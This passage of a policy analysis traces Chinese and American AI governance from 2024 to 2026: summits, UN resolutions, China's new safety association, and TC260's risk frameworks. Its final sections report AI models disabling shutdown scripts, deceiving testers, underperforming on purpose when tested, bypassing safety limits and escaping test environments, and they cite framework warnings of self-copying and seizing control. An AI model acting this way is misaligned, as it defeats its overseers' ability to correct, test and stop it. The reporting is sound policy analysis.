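Foreign Minister Wang Yi and the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, agreed in August 2024 to hold a second round of talks "at an appropriate time", as AI Safety in China reported. The second round had not taken place by the end of the year, but Biden and Xi agreed in November that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

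### Seoul, a week later

South Korea and Britain hosted the second AI summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It produced more specific commitments on frontier models, but China's government joined none of them. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the governments that backed each text, and the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the companies that made commitments.

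| Document | Who joined | China's part |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, with a statement on AI safety science (21 May) | The ten countries and EU of Bletchley's second day | Not invited to the leaders' session |
| Ministerial Statement (22 May) | 27 countries and the EU | Attended but did not join |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (21 May) | 16 companies | Zhipu was the only Chinese company |

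The Ministerial Statement is the revealing document, because China could presumably have joined it. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024) lists 19 governments among the main participants, and China is the only one that did not adopt the statement. Most of the countries at Bletchley did, including India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, so support was not limited to the West.

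In it, the ministers planned to identify thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe, and to develop proposals before the next summit, in France. Their examples were models that help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They also accepted a growing role in promoting outside evaluations of frontier models, and planned to share test data through their AI safety institutes.

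China's reasons are not clear. Outside evaluation and shared test data are more likely obstacles than the fear of models escaping oversight, since Chinese officials had often called for human control. China had no AI safety institute at the time, and joining would have tied it to a network that the United States and Britain had started without it. The exchange in Geneva the week before suggests that relations had also soured since Bletchley.

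Zhipu, the Beijing company behind one of the chatbots that Colville's group tested, accepted stricter terms than its government had. The 16 companies that signed promised to publish frameworks defining which risks they would consider intolerable, and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, spoke of aligning AI with "human values and ethical standards". Tencent also attended the summit but did not sign. The commitments were voluntary, and Zhipu's signature does not bind or represent the Chinese state, although the company would probably not have signed against its regulators' wishes.

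Britain and the United States had by now settled on testing whether frontier models could cause a catastrophe, using government testers where possible, and on spreading the method through a network of institutes. CSIS noted that Japan, South Korea and Canada were setting up institutes too. Chinese officials had endorsed testing in principle since July 2023, but their texts contain no thresholds and mention weapons and hacking only briefly. The Shanghai Declaration, which China's annual AI conference issued in July 2024, comes closest to the British and American approach. It calls for preventing hackers and terrorists from misusing AI.

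### China's UN resolution

On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a non-binding Chinese resolution on helping developing countries to build and use AI. It followed an American resolution of 21 March, also non-binding, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. Each government co-sponsored the other's text, though China did so only at the last minute, according to Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024).

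Much of the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) concerns training, internet connections, finance and joint research. Under the resolution, rich countries should transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", a condition that leaves the owner free to refuse. Paragraph 6 comes closest to Beijing's own grievances, calling for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI.

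The texts that China wrote alone differ noticeably from those it had to negotiate:

| Claim | Zhang, July 2023 | Initiative, October 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | UN resolution, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | A "pause button" for critical moments | AI "always remains under human control" | Concern about "unintended issues of control" | Absent |
| Equal rights to develop AI | Equal access for developing countries | Equal rights whatever the "social system" | Help for developing countries, but no right | "Equal opportunities" |
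| No exclusive blocs | Opposes "exclusive clubs" | Opposes "exclusive groups" | Absent | Absent |
| UN as main channel | "Central coordinating role" | UN discussions on a new institution | "Existing international fora" and future summits | Central role, but only in development cooperation |
| No technology barriers | Opposes "technological barriers" | Opposes "unilateral coercive measures" | Absent | "Non-discriminatory business environment" |

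The first two columns endorse many safety measures: testing, early warning of risks, ethical review, accountable companies and the human ability to stop an AI system. None of the texts specifies who would run the tests, what result would block a release, or whether foreigners could check. Chinese officials resisted rules written by a small group of countries and any limit on China's access to technology. They also insisted that each state be free to regulate according to its own political system, which would protect content control from foreign objections.

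Beijing got less than it had asked for on the UN's role. The General Assembly supported a "central and coordinating role" for the organisation in development cooperation, but that wording does not cover who should govern frontier models.

### Two readings of "access"

China's emphasis on access may be sincere. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reported that Fu Cong, by then China's UN ambassador, said the government had proposed the resolution because the gap between the developed North and the developing South was widening. More than 140 countries sponsored it. The demand did not originate in Beijing. At the Security Council in July 2023, Mozambique's delegate had asked advanced countries to share technological knowledge, and the United Arab Emirates' delegate had warned that heavy regulation would hurt emerging economies. China later co-hosted a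 UN meeting on the subject with Zambia.

China's argument for access can also be read as a defence against export controls in more respectable language. The best evidence for this reading comes from the day of the vote, when Fu was asked about a US Treasury proposal of 21 June to restrict American investment in Chinese AI and chips. Fu said that China was "firmly opposed to these sanctions" and that US actions did not foster the inclusive business environment the resolution called for. A year earlier, Zhang had similarly put the complaint about obstruction inside a principle on fairness to developing countries. China counts itself as a developing country, so it can present a restriction aimed mainly at its own laboratories as harm to developing countries as a whole.

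Both motives are probably real, and they explain different parts of the texts. A government that cared only about chips would not have needed a resolution mostly about skills and connectivity, except perhaps to win votes. But the lines on supply chains and coercive measures would do little for a country whose main problem is unreliable electricity. The defensive motive seems to have been stronger when Chinese officials talked to Americans, since the protest against US restrictions is the sharpest point in their account of the Geneva talks.

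The disagreement matters for safety because the US government justified its chip controls partly as a way to slow China's military AI, while Beijing saw them as a threat to *anquan*. A Chinese official could therefore call for human control of AI and an end to the chip controls in the same speech without seeing any contradiction.

### The Third Plenum

China's most authoritative statement of the period was meant for officials at home. On 18 July 2024 the Party's Central Committee, a body of about 200 senior officials, adopted a long decision on reform at its Third Plenum, the meeting in each five-year term that traditionally deals with the economy. It includes a clause ordering the state to establish a system of AI safety supervision (建立人工智能安全监管制度).

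The safety clause comes in the chapter on national security, in a paragraph on public safety that also covers disaster relief, workplace accidents, the safety of food and drugs, and biosecurity. The leadership dealt with generative AI in a passage on managing online content, and with AI as a strategic industry in another passage. So *anquan* in the safety clause probably refers to more than censorship. Its placement suggests that the leadership had begun to see AI as a possible cause of accidents and emergencies, as well as of forbidden speech.

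The clause has limits as evidence. It is only a few words long and does not mention frontier models, loss of control or which agency should do the supervising. Its placement alongside cybersecurity in the same sentence favoured the CAC and the bodies around it. A Party decision also binds companies only once a ministry or legislature acts on it. TC260 published the first version of its risk framework that September, but companies did not have to follow it.

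## January to July 2025: Washington turns from safety to dominance while Beijing founds a safety body

On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. Anyone could download it, and it soon shook financial markets around the world. The World Economic Forum (2025) noted a buzz at its annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos about how well the model reasoned, how little it had cost to train, and the fact that a Chinese company had built it despite strict export restrictions.

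In the weeks that followed, Premier Li Qiang and then Xi met DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, in Beijing. Singer, Elmgren and Guest argue in their 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, that the government has since put more emphasis on using AI for economic growth, spreading it through the economy and doing without foreign technology. In DigiChina's forum *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, independent researcher Kristy Loke thinks DeepSeek did not change the strategy, because the government was already supporting a market-led industry and expected to compete with the United States through wide adoption rather than a race to human-level AI. Both views can be right if R1 made an existing policy more urgent.

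Singer and colleagues also suggest that success might make Beijing more careful. China blocks most foreign chatbots, so their failures are unlikely to affect many Chinese users, but the government would have to deal with a dangerous model from a Chinese laboratory. R1 made such a model easier to imagine.

Trump rescinded Biden's 2023 executive order on AI within hours of taking office, before the markets had reacted to DeepSeek's R1 model. DeepSeek cannot explain the turn away from Biden's safety rules, but it did affect what came next. By February, members of Congress were trying to limit the use of DeepSeek's products over security concerns, according to AP's *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). By July, the White House wanted American open-weight models to compete with Chinese ones.

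### Ding Xuexiang at Davos

On 21 January Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's innermost leadership group, took a question about AI after a speech at Davos. According to the official summary, the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), he warned that "disorderly competition" among countries would turn AI into a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. MIRI, quoting a video of the session, has "reckless competition", which sounds more like a warning about the technology itself, while the official wording is closer to a complaint about how states behave.

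Ding compared safety to a car's brakes, saying that a driver on an expressway would not feel safe pressing the accelerator without knowing that the brakes worked. In this comparison, safety makes speed possible, so it supports controls on AI but not a slower pace. Ding added that China would not "engage in excessive international competition" and already had robust regulation, which implied that the problem lay mainly with others.

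Ding proposed giving the United Nations the central role, as earlier Chinese statements had. He also cited the UN's work on nuclear safety and biosecurity as a model, and asked for "strong and effective rules" that all countries would help to write. Nuclear safeguards involve inspectors, but Ding did not mention inspection, so it is unclear whether the comparison meant more than respect for the UN. It was still a stronger precedent than the voluntary cooperation proposed in most Chinese texts of 2023 and 2024, and Ding was much more senior than the ambassadors and vice ministers who had delivered most of those texts.

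### Who signed in Paris, and why

France and India chaired the third AI summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. China, more than 50 other countries, the EU and the African Union signed the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), but the United States and Britain did not.

China's signature on the Paris statement is weaker evidence of concern about frontier AI than its signature at Bletchley. The statement mostly covers access to AI, jobs, energy use and market concentration. In its single paragraph on safety, the signatories commended the earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised more work on transparency and on risks to "information integrity". They did not repeat Bletchley's language about catastrophic harm or control, or set thresholds of the kind ministers had discussed in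 Seoul. The statement also included several things Beijing wanted: help for developing countries, open models that comply with each country's own rules, a UN scientific panel and a UN dialogue on AI governance. It listed China's annual AI conference among the next milestones. In return, China accepted a reference to AI that is "human rights based".

Vice President JD Vance set out the American position in a speech to the summit. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), Vance had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and said that the future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The speech contained several separate arguments:

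- Excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. Vance's examples were European, including the cost to small firms of complying with the EU's privacy law.
- Safety rules protect the companies that are already ahead. When a large incumbent asks for regulation, Vance said, governments should ask whether the public or the incumbent would benefit.
- AI should be free of ideological bias, and American AI would not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship".
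- Countries that buy subsidised technology from authoritarian regimes are "chaining" themselves to a master that wants to get into their information infrastructure. Vance did not name China, but the examples were CCTV cameras and 5G equipment.

The argument about incumbents has some force, because large companies can absorb compliance costs that would sink a start-up. But it only gives a reason to distrust a company's proposals. It doesn't show that a model could not help someone make a weapon, and it doesn't apply to scientists who sell nothing. Vance did take some dangers seriously, promising to protect American AI and chips from theft and to keep adversaries from acquiring capabilities that threaten Americans. In Chinese, all of that would count as *anquan*. But the American position no longer covered the risk of American models behaving badly on their own.

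Britain's official reason for not signing was nearly the opposite of Vance's objection to too much regulation. A government spokesperson told the BBC that Britain agreed with much of the declaration, but that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with the challenge AI poses to national security (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). A British minister, Twycross (2025), repeated this almost word for word in a July letter to a member of the House of Lords.

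Many observers doubted the British explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on AI and society, said it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with in the statement. UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed the refusal as a chance to keep working closely with American partners. Downing Street denied that Washington had influenced the decision. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* argues that the causes may be domestic, noting that the government had also delayed its AI bill indefinitely.

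The text gives the official reason mixed support. The signatories limited the statement to civil uses of AI, so it could hardly cover national security in depth. But they did so "in line with the approach of previous Summits", and Britain had accepted that limit when it hosted the first summit at Bletchley, where the text was stronger on dangerous models. A government that cared about frontier security could reasonably have found the Paris version not worth signing, although it could also have signed it and lost nothing. The evidence does not settle which consideration decided the matter.

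Chinese state media made use of the split. China Daily (2025) cited analysts who thought the American absence gave Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative "greater relevance".

### China's answer to the safety institutes

A group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at an official side event in Paris, describing it as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance and the Shanghai Qizhi Institute hosted the event.

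Most of what outsiders know about the association comes from Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people and surveyed hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents. They published in June 2025, four months after the launch. Their method is better at showing how insiders built the institution than what senior leaders thought of it, because for the leaders' views it relies on inference from speeches and on what well-connected people are willing to say.

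The association's most prominent founders are Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Fu Ying. Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Xue advises the State Council and heads the Tsinghua institute that co-hosted the launch. Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warned the UN Security Council in 2023 about human extinction. Fu, a former vice foreign minister, announced the association in Paris and in a newspaper article, though its website does not list her.

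The association is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research organisations under the industry ministry. One of those two, the China Center for Information Industry Development, is an odd choice because it mostly supports industry and has done little on AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to provide administrative help, or to argue for development among people who care about safety.

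Making the body a network let the government avoid choosing between several groups in Beijing and Shanghai that had been competing during 2024 to become China's official institute. Some had put up websites claiming the role. Canada, France and India had also built their institutes out of existing organisations.

Singer and colleagues found no dedicated staff, research teams or budget at the association. Its phone number and address are at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. Britain's institute, by comparison, began with £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. Fu said the Chinese association had government support, but the researchers could not establish which part of the government gave it. They suggest the National Development and Reform Commission as one possibility.

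The association represents China in talks with foreign institutes and advises the government, but it does not test models. The British and American institutes, with developers' cooperation, test models for abilities such as helping a novice mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Some of the Chinese association's members run their own tests, on subjects ranging from output that harms China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues found the quality of this work hard to judge.

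The association's name puts "safety" before "development" in English, but the order is reversed in Chinese (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络). The wording also varies in the document that the founders handed out in Paris, which Singer and colleagues reprint in both languages. In the English text the founders ask for "early warning thresholds" for AI that could cause a catastrophe or threaten humanity's survival. In the Chinese text they ask for early warning about such systems without mentioning thresholds. The difference is small, but thresholds were the part of the Seoul agenda that would have constrained developers.

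Even the Chinese version of the Paris document goes further than anything the government had published. It calls for the means to stop people from distributing and running dangerous models, and for scientific agreement on red lines. It also gives safety institutes a role beside the UN, which Beijing normally treats as the main channel. The demand to stop distribution is hard to reconcile with Chinese companies' preference for open-weight models. Fu defended such models in her article, disagreeing with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. She conceded that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that outsiders can find their faults more easily. Her argument is fair for bugs, but it doesn't address models that are dangerous because they work well.

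Singer and colleagues conclude that officials probably backed the body more because they wanted to take part in international discussions than because they feared catastrophe. The body's limited resources support this conclusion, since a government that wanted to know what its companies' models could do would need people to test them.

The founding director of the US AI Safety Institute resigned after Trump took office, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It kept many of its functions and still had testing staff, which China's new safety body lacked. Cooperation between the two was unlikely in any case, because Washington had put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organisations, and some members of Congress wanted to limit joint AI research with China. Singapore, however, had worked with BAAI on red-teaming,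 and Britain's institute had approached Chinese organisations.

### How far the scientists' warnings travelled

The association's founders had for years warned of AI's dangers in stronger terms than the government. At the Shanghai AI conference in 2024, Yao said that humans had found a way to create a far more powerful species and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". In June 2025, according to MIRI, he predicted that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people. Zeng signed the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause on giant AI experiments, and a statement two months later that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Xue and Yao co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems".

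These are prominent people. Xi has written a public letter praising Yao's scientific work. Xue chaired the science ministry's advisory body, which published ethical norms in 2021 that included a call to keep AI under human control. Zeng sits on a national committee on AI governance. Many Western scientists who signed the same statements have had less access to their own governments.

The clearest result of their efforts is the association. Their effect on official language is harder to establish, and the main case for judging it is the Politburo's April 2025 session.

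### Xi's remarks in April 2025

The Politburo holds a study session roughly every six weeks, where an expert lectures on one topic and Xi gives a speech. The session on 25 April 2025 was the second on AI, after one in October 2018. The official account, in CSET's translation of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), is mostly about catching up. Xi told the leadership to confront the gaps in China's abilities, to "win superiority in the field of AI", and to master high-end chips and basic software so that China could rely on its own. He promised support through taxes, government purchasing and education.

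One of the six paragraphs on Xi's remarks deals with risk. Xi said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges", and called for faster work on laws, policies and ethical rules, and for systems of "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response". These measures later appeared in Xi's July 2026 speech and in TC260's framework. The call for laws did not revive the shelved general AI law.

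The specialists in DigiChina's forum read this paragraph in three ways. Singer called it Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far and a sign that CnAISDA was gaining influence. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed. She pointed out that the account did not mention large language models, agents or human-level AI, and that the invited lecturer, Zheng Nanning, specialised in computer vision rather than in the systems causing the excitement. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI took a middle position, arguing that Xi had amplified existing priorities without redirecting them. They noted that the leadership had never before called AI risks "unprecedented", and that such accounts usually give safety a sentence or two.

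ChinaTalk observed that Xi's list of monitoring, early warning and emergency response was close to the language of the documents that CnAISDA had circulated in Paris, which could connect the paragraph to the scientists. But Wagner and Zhou found similar mechanisms in the ethical norms of 2021 and in a national emergency plan that the government revised in February 2025. Their finding weakens the case for CnAISDA's influence more than the case for Xue's, since the 2021 norms came from the body that Xue chaired.

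The second piece of evidence is weaker. Singer pointed to Xi's description of AI as a "public good", which resembles a phrase in a 2024 statement by Chinese and Western scientists, and Xue had led the drafting of a paper on the same idea. But the public good in Xue's paper is AI *safety*, which gives countries a reason to pay jointly for precautions. Xi was describing AI itself, which he wanted to share with developing countries, so if his speechwriters borrowed the phrase, they changed its meaning.

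Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, by contrast, thinks the leadership saw falling behind on AI as an existential threat, and he read the passage on chips as a direct response to American controls. The amount of space in the official account favours his reading, although a leader can worry about both. The text included none of the founders' specific proposals, such as red lines or a way to stop the spread of dangerous models. On the same day, the standards authority published the generative AI standard that begins with core socialist values.

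### Two action plans, three days apart

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. On 26 July, Li Qiang announced China's Global AI Governance Action Plan at the Shanghai AI conference, according to *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) from ANSI, the American standards institute. The table compares the two plans, using AGORA's copy of the American text, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the summary in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025).

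| Subject | United States, 23 July | China, 26 July |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Repeal federal rules that hinder AI; limit AI funding for states with burdensome rules | Manage AI by category and risk tier, in an "innovation-friendly policy environment" |
| Testing | Federal evaluation of national security risks in frontier models; research on understanding and controlling AI | A "risk testing and evaluation system", and mutual recognition of safety assessments |
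| Open models | Federal support for open models "founded on American values" | Cross-border open-source communities, with safety guidelines |
| Exports | Sell the full range of American AI technology to allies; enforce and tighten chip controls | "Reduce and remove technology barriers" |
| International bodies | Counter Chinese influence in them | The UN as "main channel" |

The American plan assigns tasks to named federal agencies, while the Chinese plan appeals to the whole world and includes almost nothing about what Chinese regulators will do at home. The table correctly suggests that China regulates its companies more strictly than the United States does, but that strictness comes from the CAC's rules, not from this plan.

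The White House plan opened with a "race to achieve global dominance" and treated federal and state rules mainly as obstacles to winning it, though it accepted that states could pass "prudent laws" that do not restrict innovation too much. It was stricter about content, telling officials to buy only language models that are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* notes that Trump signed an executive order to this effect the same day. This is much milder than Chinese content control, because a company can refuse and still sell to everyone else, but it does mean the government takes a position on what a model should say.

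Despite Vance's speech, the American plan is more specific than the Chinese one on frontier risks. The White House conceded that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", and told the Pentagon's research agency to work with CAISI on making AI systems easier to interpret and control. It also called for investment in biosecurity and for government evaluators to be at the forefront of testing frontier models for national security risks, but it did not require companies to submit their models.

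The Chinese government asked for timely risk assessments, shared information about threats and traceable AI services. It did not mention biological weapons, loss of human control or catastrophic risk, although CnAISDA had raised catastrophic risk in Paris five months earlier. Singer and colleagues had named this conference in advance as an early test of the association's influence, and judged by the text, the association did poorly. The government may have omitted these risks partly because it wanted wording that foreign governments could agree on, but the Bletchley Declaration also needed such agreement and still used the word "catastrophic".

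CAISI's tasks also included testing Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. Beijing had its own official test of the political content of Chinese chatbots, but wanted the opposite results.

**Open models.** The two governments came closest on this issue. Biden's order had required testing before release for any model, open or closed, whose training used more than a set amount of computing, according to Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models*. Trump's officials let developers choose whether to release their models openly, and promised a "supportive environment" for open models. Their reason was partly strategic, since open models could become global standards. The worry, according to Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025), was that Chinese models such as DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen already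 underpinned research and industry in many countries and appealed to governments that did not want to depend on an American supplier.

China's plan also favoured openness, though it said only "non-sensitive" technology should flow freely, and it emphasised shared platforms and lower costs for poorer countries. Neither government explained how anyone would withdraw an open model that turned out to be dangerous, and competition gave both a reason to avoid the question.

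The White House wanted to sell American chips, models and software as a package to any country willing to join "America's AI alliance", and to close loopholes in the controls on chipmaking equipment. Its practice was less consistent, since Trump had pledged in mid-July to let Nvidia and AMD sell advanced chips to China, according to *White House Resets U.S. AI Policy*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The Chinese text was milder than the 2023 Initiative. It called for fewer technology barriers but dropped the Initiative's complaint about "unilateral coercive measures", perhaps because Beijing wanted signatures from countries that did not want to take sides.

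The Chinese government considered the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that sets telecoms standards, one of the proper places to write rules for AI. The White House listed it among the bodies where, it said, too many efforts had led to "burdensome regulations" or had come under the influence of Chinese companies that wanted to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. China also backed the UN's new scientific panel and its dialogue on AI governance. In Shanghai, Li proposed a new organisation for AI cooperation, which China founded a year later as WAICO.

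## September 2024 to September 2026: the official list of AI risks grows

In September 2024, TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, included biological weapons and loss of human control in the first version of its domestic AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has revised every September since. The action plan that Li Qiang announced in July 2025 mentioned neither risk.

The framework is not binding. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, described version 3.0 in China Daily as a benchmark that regulators may follow when overseeing AI products. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) compare version 2.0 to the voluntary risk guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but they expect Beijing to turn its guide into binding standards much faster. Early signs support this expectation.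 In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan for the standards needed to implement it, and by October some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading risks.

Sheehan and Singer conclude that the main readers of TC260's framework are Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. That makes its warnings better evidence of official thinking than the same words in a speech abroad, which could be mostly diplomacy. The authorities released version 2.0 at China's own cybersecurity week, not at the UN General Assembly a week later. TC260 also published official English translations and presented version 1.0 as a way to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, so it probably had foreign readers in mind too.

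The national computer emergency response centre, which answers to the CAC, organised the work on version 2.0, and its acknowledgements include Alibaba and Huawei. TC260 worked on version 3.0 with companies and research institutes, including the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technical support centre, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

| Version | Released | Classes of risk | Where loss of control appears |
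|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | Inherent, application | Last of the "ethical risks" of applying AI |
| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | Inherent, application, secondary | A secondary risk, backed by a new governance principle |
| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | The same three | A secondary risk, with related behaviour listed as a fault in models |

### Three kinds of risk

Inherent risks come from the technology itself. They include models that invent facts, training data poisoned by an attacker, and back doors in chips. Application risks come from how people use AI, and include fraud, automated cyberattacks and the spread of forbidden content. Secondary risks, which the English version also calls "derivative", are the wider effects on society, such as lost jobs, strain on electricity and water supplies, and emotional dependence on chatbots.

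TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) had only the first two classes, and listed effects on society under the "cognitive" and "ethical" risks of applying AI. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, also dates the third class to 2025, although Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* attributes all three classes to version 1.0.

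The new class let TC260 be franker about work. In 2024 it said only that AI was changing "traditional views on employment, fertility, and education". A year later it said AI was weakening the value of labour and causing a marked fall in demand for traditional jobs.

In version 1.0, TC260 had already warned that AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and had told developers to keep sensitive data on such weapons out of training. In version 2.0 it also explained why keeping this knowledge out is difficult. Developers train models on very broad collections of text, which may include the basic science behind these weapons, and some systems can also look up outside documents while they answer. Sheehan and Singer say this may be the government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern training inevitably takes in such knowledge.

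Version 2.0 covers nearly 30 risks, but Sheehan and Singer think political content still comes first for the Party. It has been the main concern of the binding AI rules so far, and they expect that to continue. Version 3.0 covers cognitive warfare, ideological security and damage to cultural diversity alongside runaway systems, according to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a column on the South Korean news site OhmyNews. The framework's length therefore shows only which risks officials have considered, and their priorities are easier to see in what they enforce.

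### Loss of control, 2024 to 2026

Version 1.0 listed loss of control last, after discrimination and changes to the social order. Under the heading "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future", TC260 described systems that might gather outside resources, copy themselves, become self-aware and attempt "to seize control from humans". As countermeasures for ethical risks, TC260 proposed that developers filter their data to prevent discrimination and that operators of AI in government, infrastructure and public safety have emergency controls. It proposed nothing specific for a system that works against its operators.

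By September 2025 TC260 could not rule out "sudden, beyond-expectation 'leaps' in intelligence", after which AI might compete with humanity for control (translated by Jiang, 2025, in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). It added to its framework a fifth governance principle, on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, and an appendix under which humans keep the final say at critical stages. It also suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" to halt systems quickly in extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an official explainer, thought one of the most important changes was that the framework brought existential risks into policy.

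A circuit breaker works only if the AI system does not interfere with it. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reported that on 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass test environments, get round safety limits and attack real systems. By then, both American and Chinese models had escaped their test environments.

Two weeks later TC260 released version 3.0. It kept loss of control as a possible secondary risk, but also listed some present-day behaviours among the inherent faults of models, under "behaviour that deviates from expectations" (行为偏离预期). To finish a task, a model may take system permissions it was not given, bypass protections, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's orders.

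A box in the text gives examples from industry reports. Some models, when told to shut down, kept working by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or hid what they had done, to get a better verdict. TC260 does not name the models or the researchers. The shutdown example closely matches an experiment that the American group Palisade Research published in 2025, in which OpenAI's o3 sometimes edited the script meant to switch it off. Chinese standards writers seem to read the same safety research as their Western counterparts and take it seriously.

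Moving this behaviour from distant social effects to faults in models could matter in practice, because a developer is responsible for faults in its own model, while nobody in particular is responsible for an uncontrollable future. TC260 also concludes that safety tests may not be valid if models behave differently when they know they are being watched. This is awkward for regulators, including the CAC, because China's system of checks before release depends on such tests.

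In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 says a trend toward recursive self-improvement has already begun to show. It asks for "attention and vigilance" but does not suggest slowing down. Concordia AI, which had monitored 47 frontier models worldwide, reported a similar finding two months earlier, according to HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026). Concordia warned that AI was compressing research cycles from years to days and leaving people much less time to review the results.

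TC260 has also strengthened the opening principles since 2024. In version 1.0 it promised timely action against threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights. Version 3.0 adds threats to "human survival and development" and calls for research on agreed norms for catastrophic AI risks.

### Innovation as the "first task"

Calling innovation the "first task" (第一要务) in version 3.0 was consistent with earlier policy. In 2024, TC260 had already put "equal emphasis on development and security" next to "prioritize the innovative development of AI". The Party has called development its "first task" in governing the country for more than 20 years, so leaving the phrase out would have been notable.

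The wording has some practical effect. TC260 wants regulators to use "sandboxes", in which companies can test new products under supervision and correct mistakes without the usual penalties. According to OhmyNews, version 3.0 sets out conditions for entering a sandbox and for exemption from liability. Wen told China Central Television, in the interview that China Daily excerpted, that there is no fixed balance between safety and innovation and precautions should depend on the specific risks that appear. This approach suits risks that show up early and in small ways, but it would work badly for a sudden "leap" of the kind TC260 described in 2025, because the first clear sign might come too late.

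Sheehan and Singer concluded in October 2025 that Beijing still gave more weight to development than to risk, in both its statements and its practice, although the growing technical detail might lead to action on some of its statements. Version 3.0 adds more technical detail but keeps the same order of priorities.

TC260 also includes two complaints that clearly serve Chinese interests. One, in a section on computing and supply chains, is that "individual countries" use export controls and technological monopolies to cut off chips, software, tools and services. The framework has had a similar entry since 2024, though the English text of version 1.0 did not mention services.

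There is a reasonable argument for calling this a safety risk, because a hospital or power company that suddenly loses software updates cannot repair its systems, and a developer may have to switch to hardware it has not tested properly. But most of the damage from export controls is commercial and strategic. Listing them as a safety risk lets officials describe the end of US controls as a safety measure. OhmyNews calls this the most notable clause in the document and says the two governments enter negotiations with different definitions of the threat.

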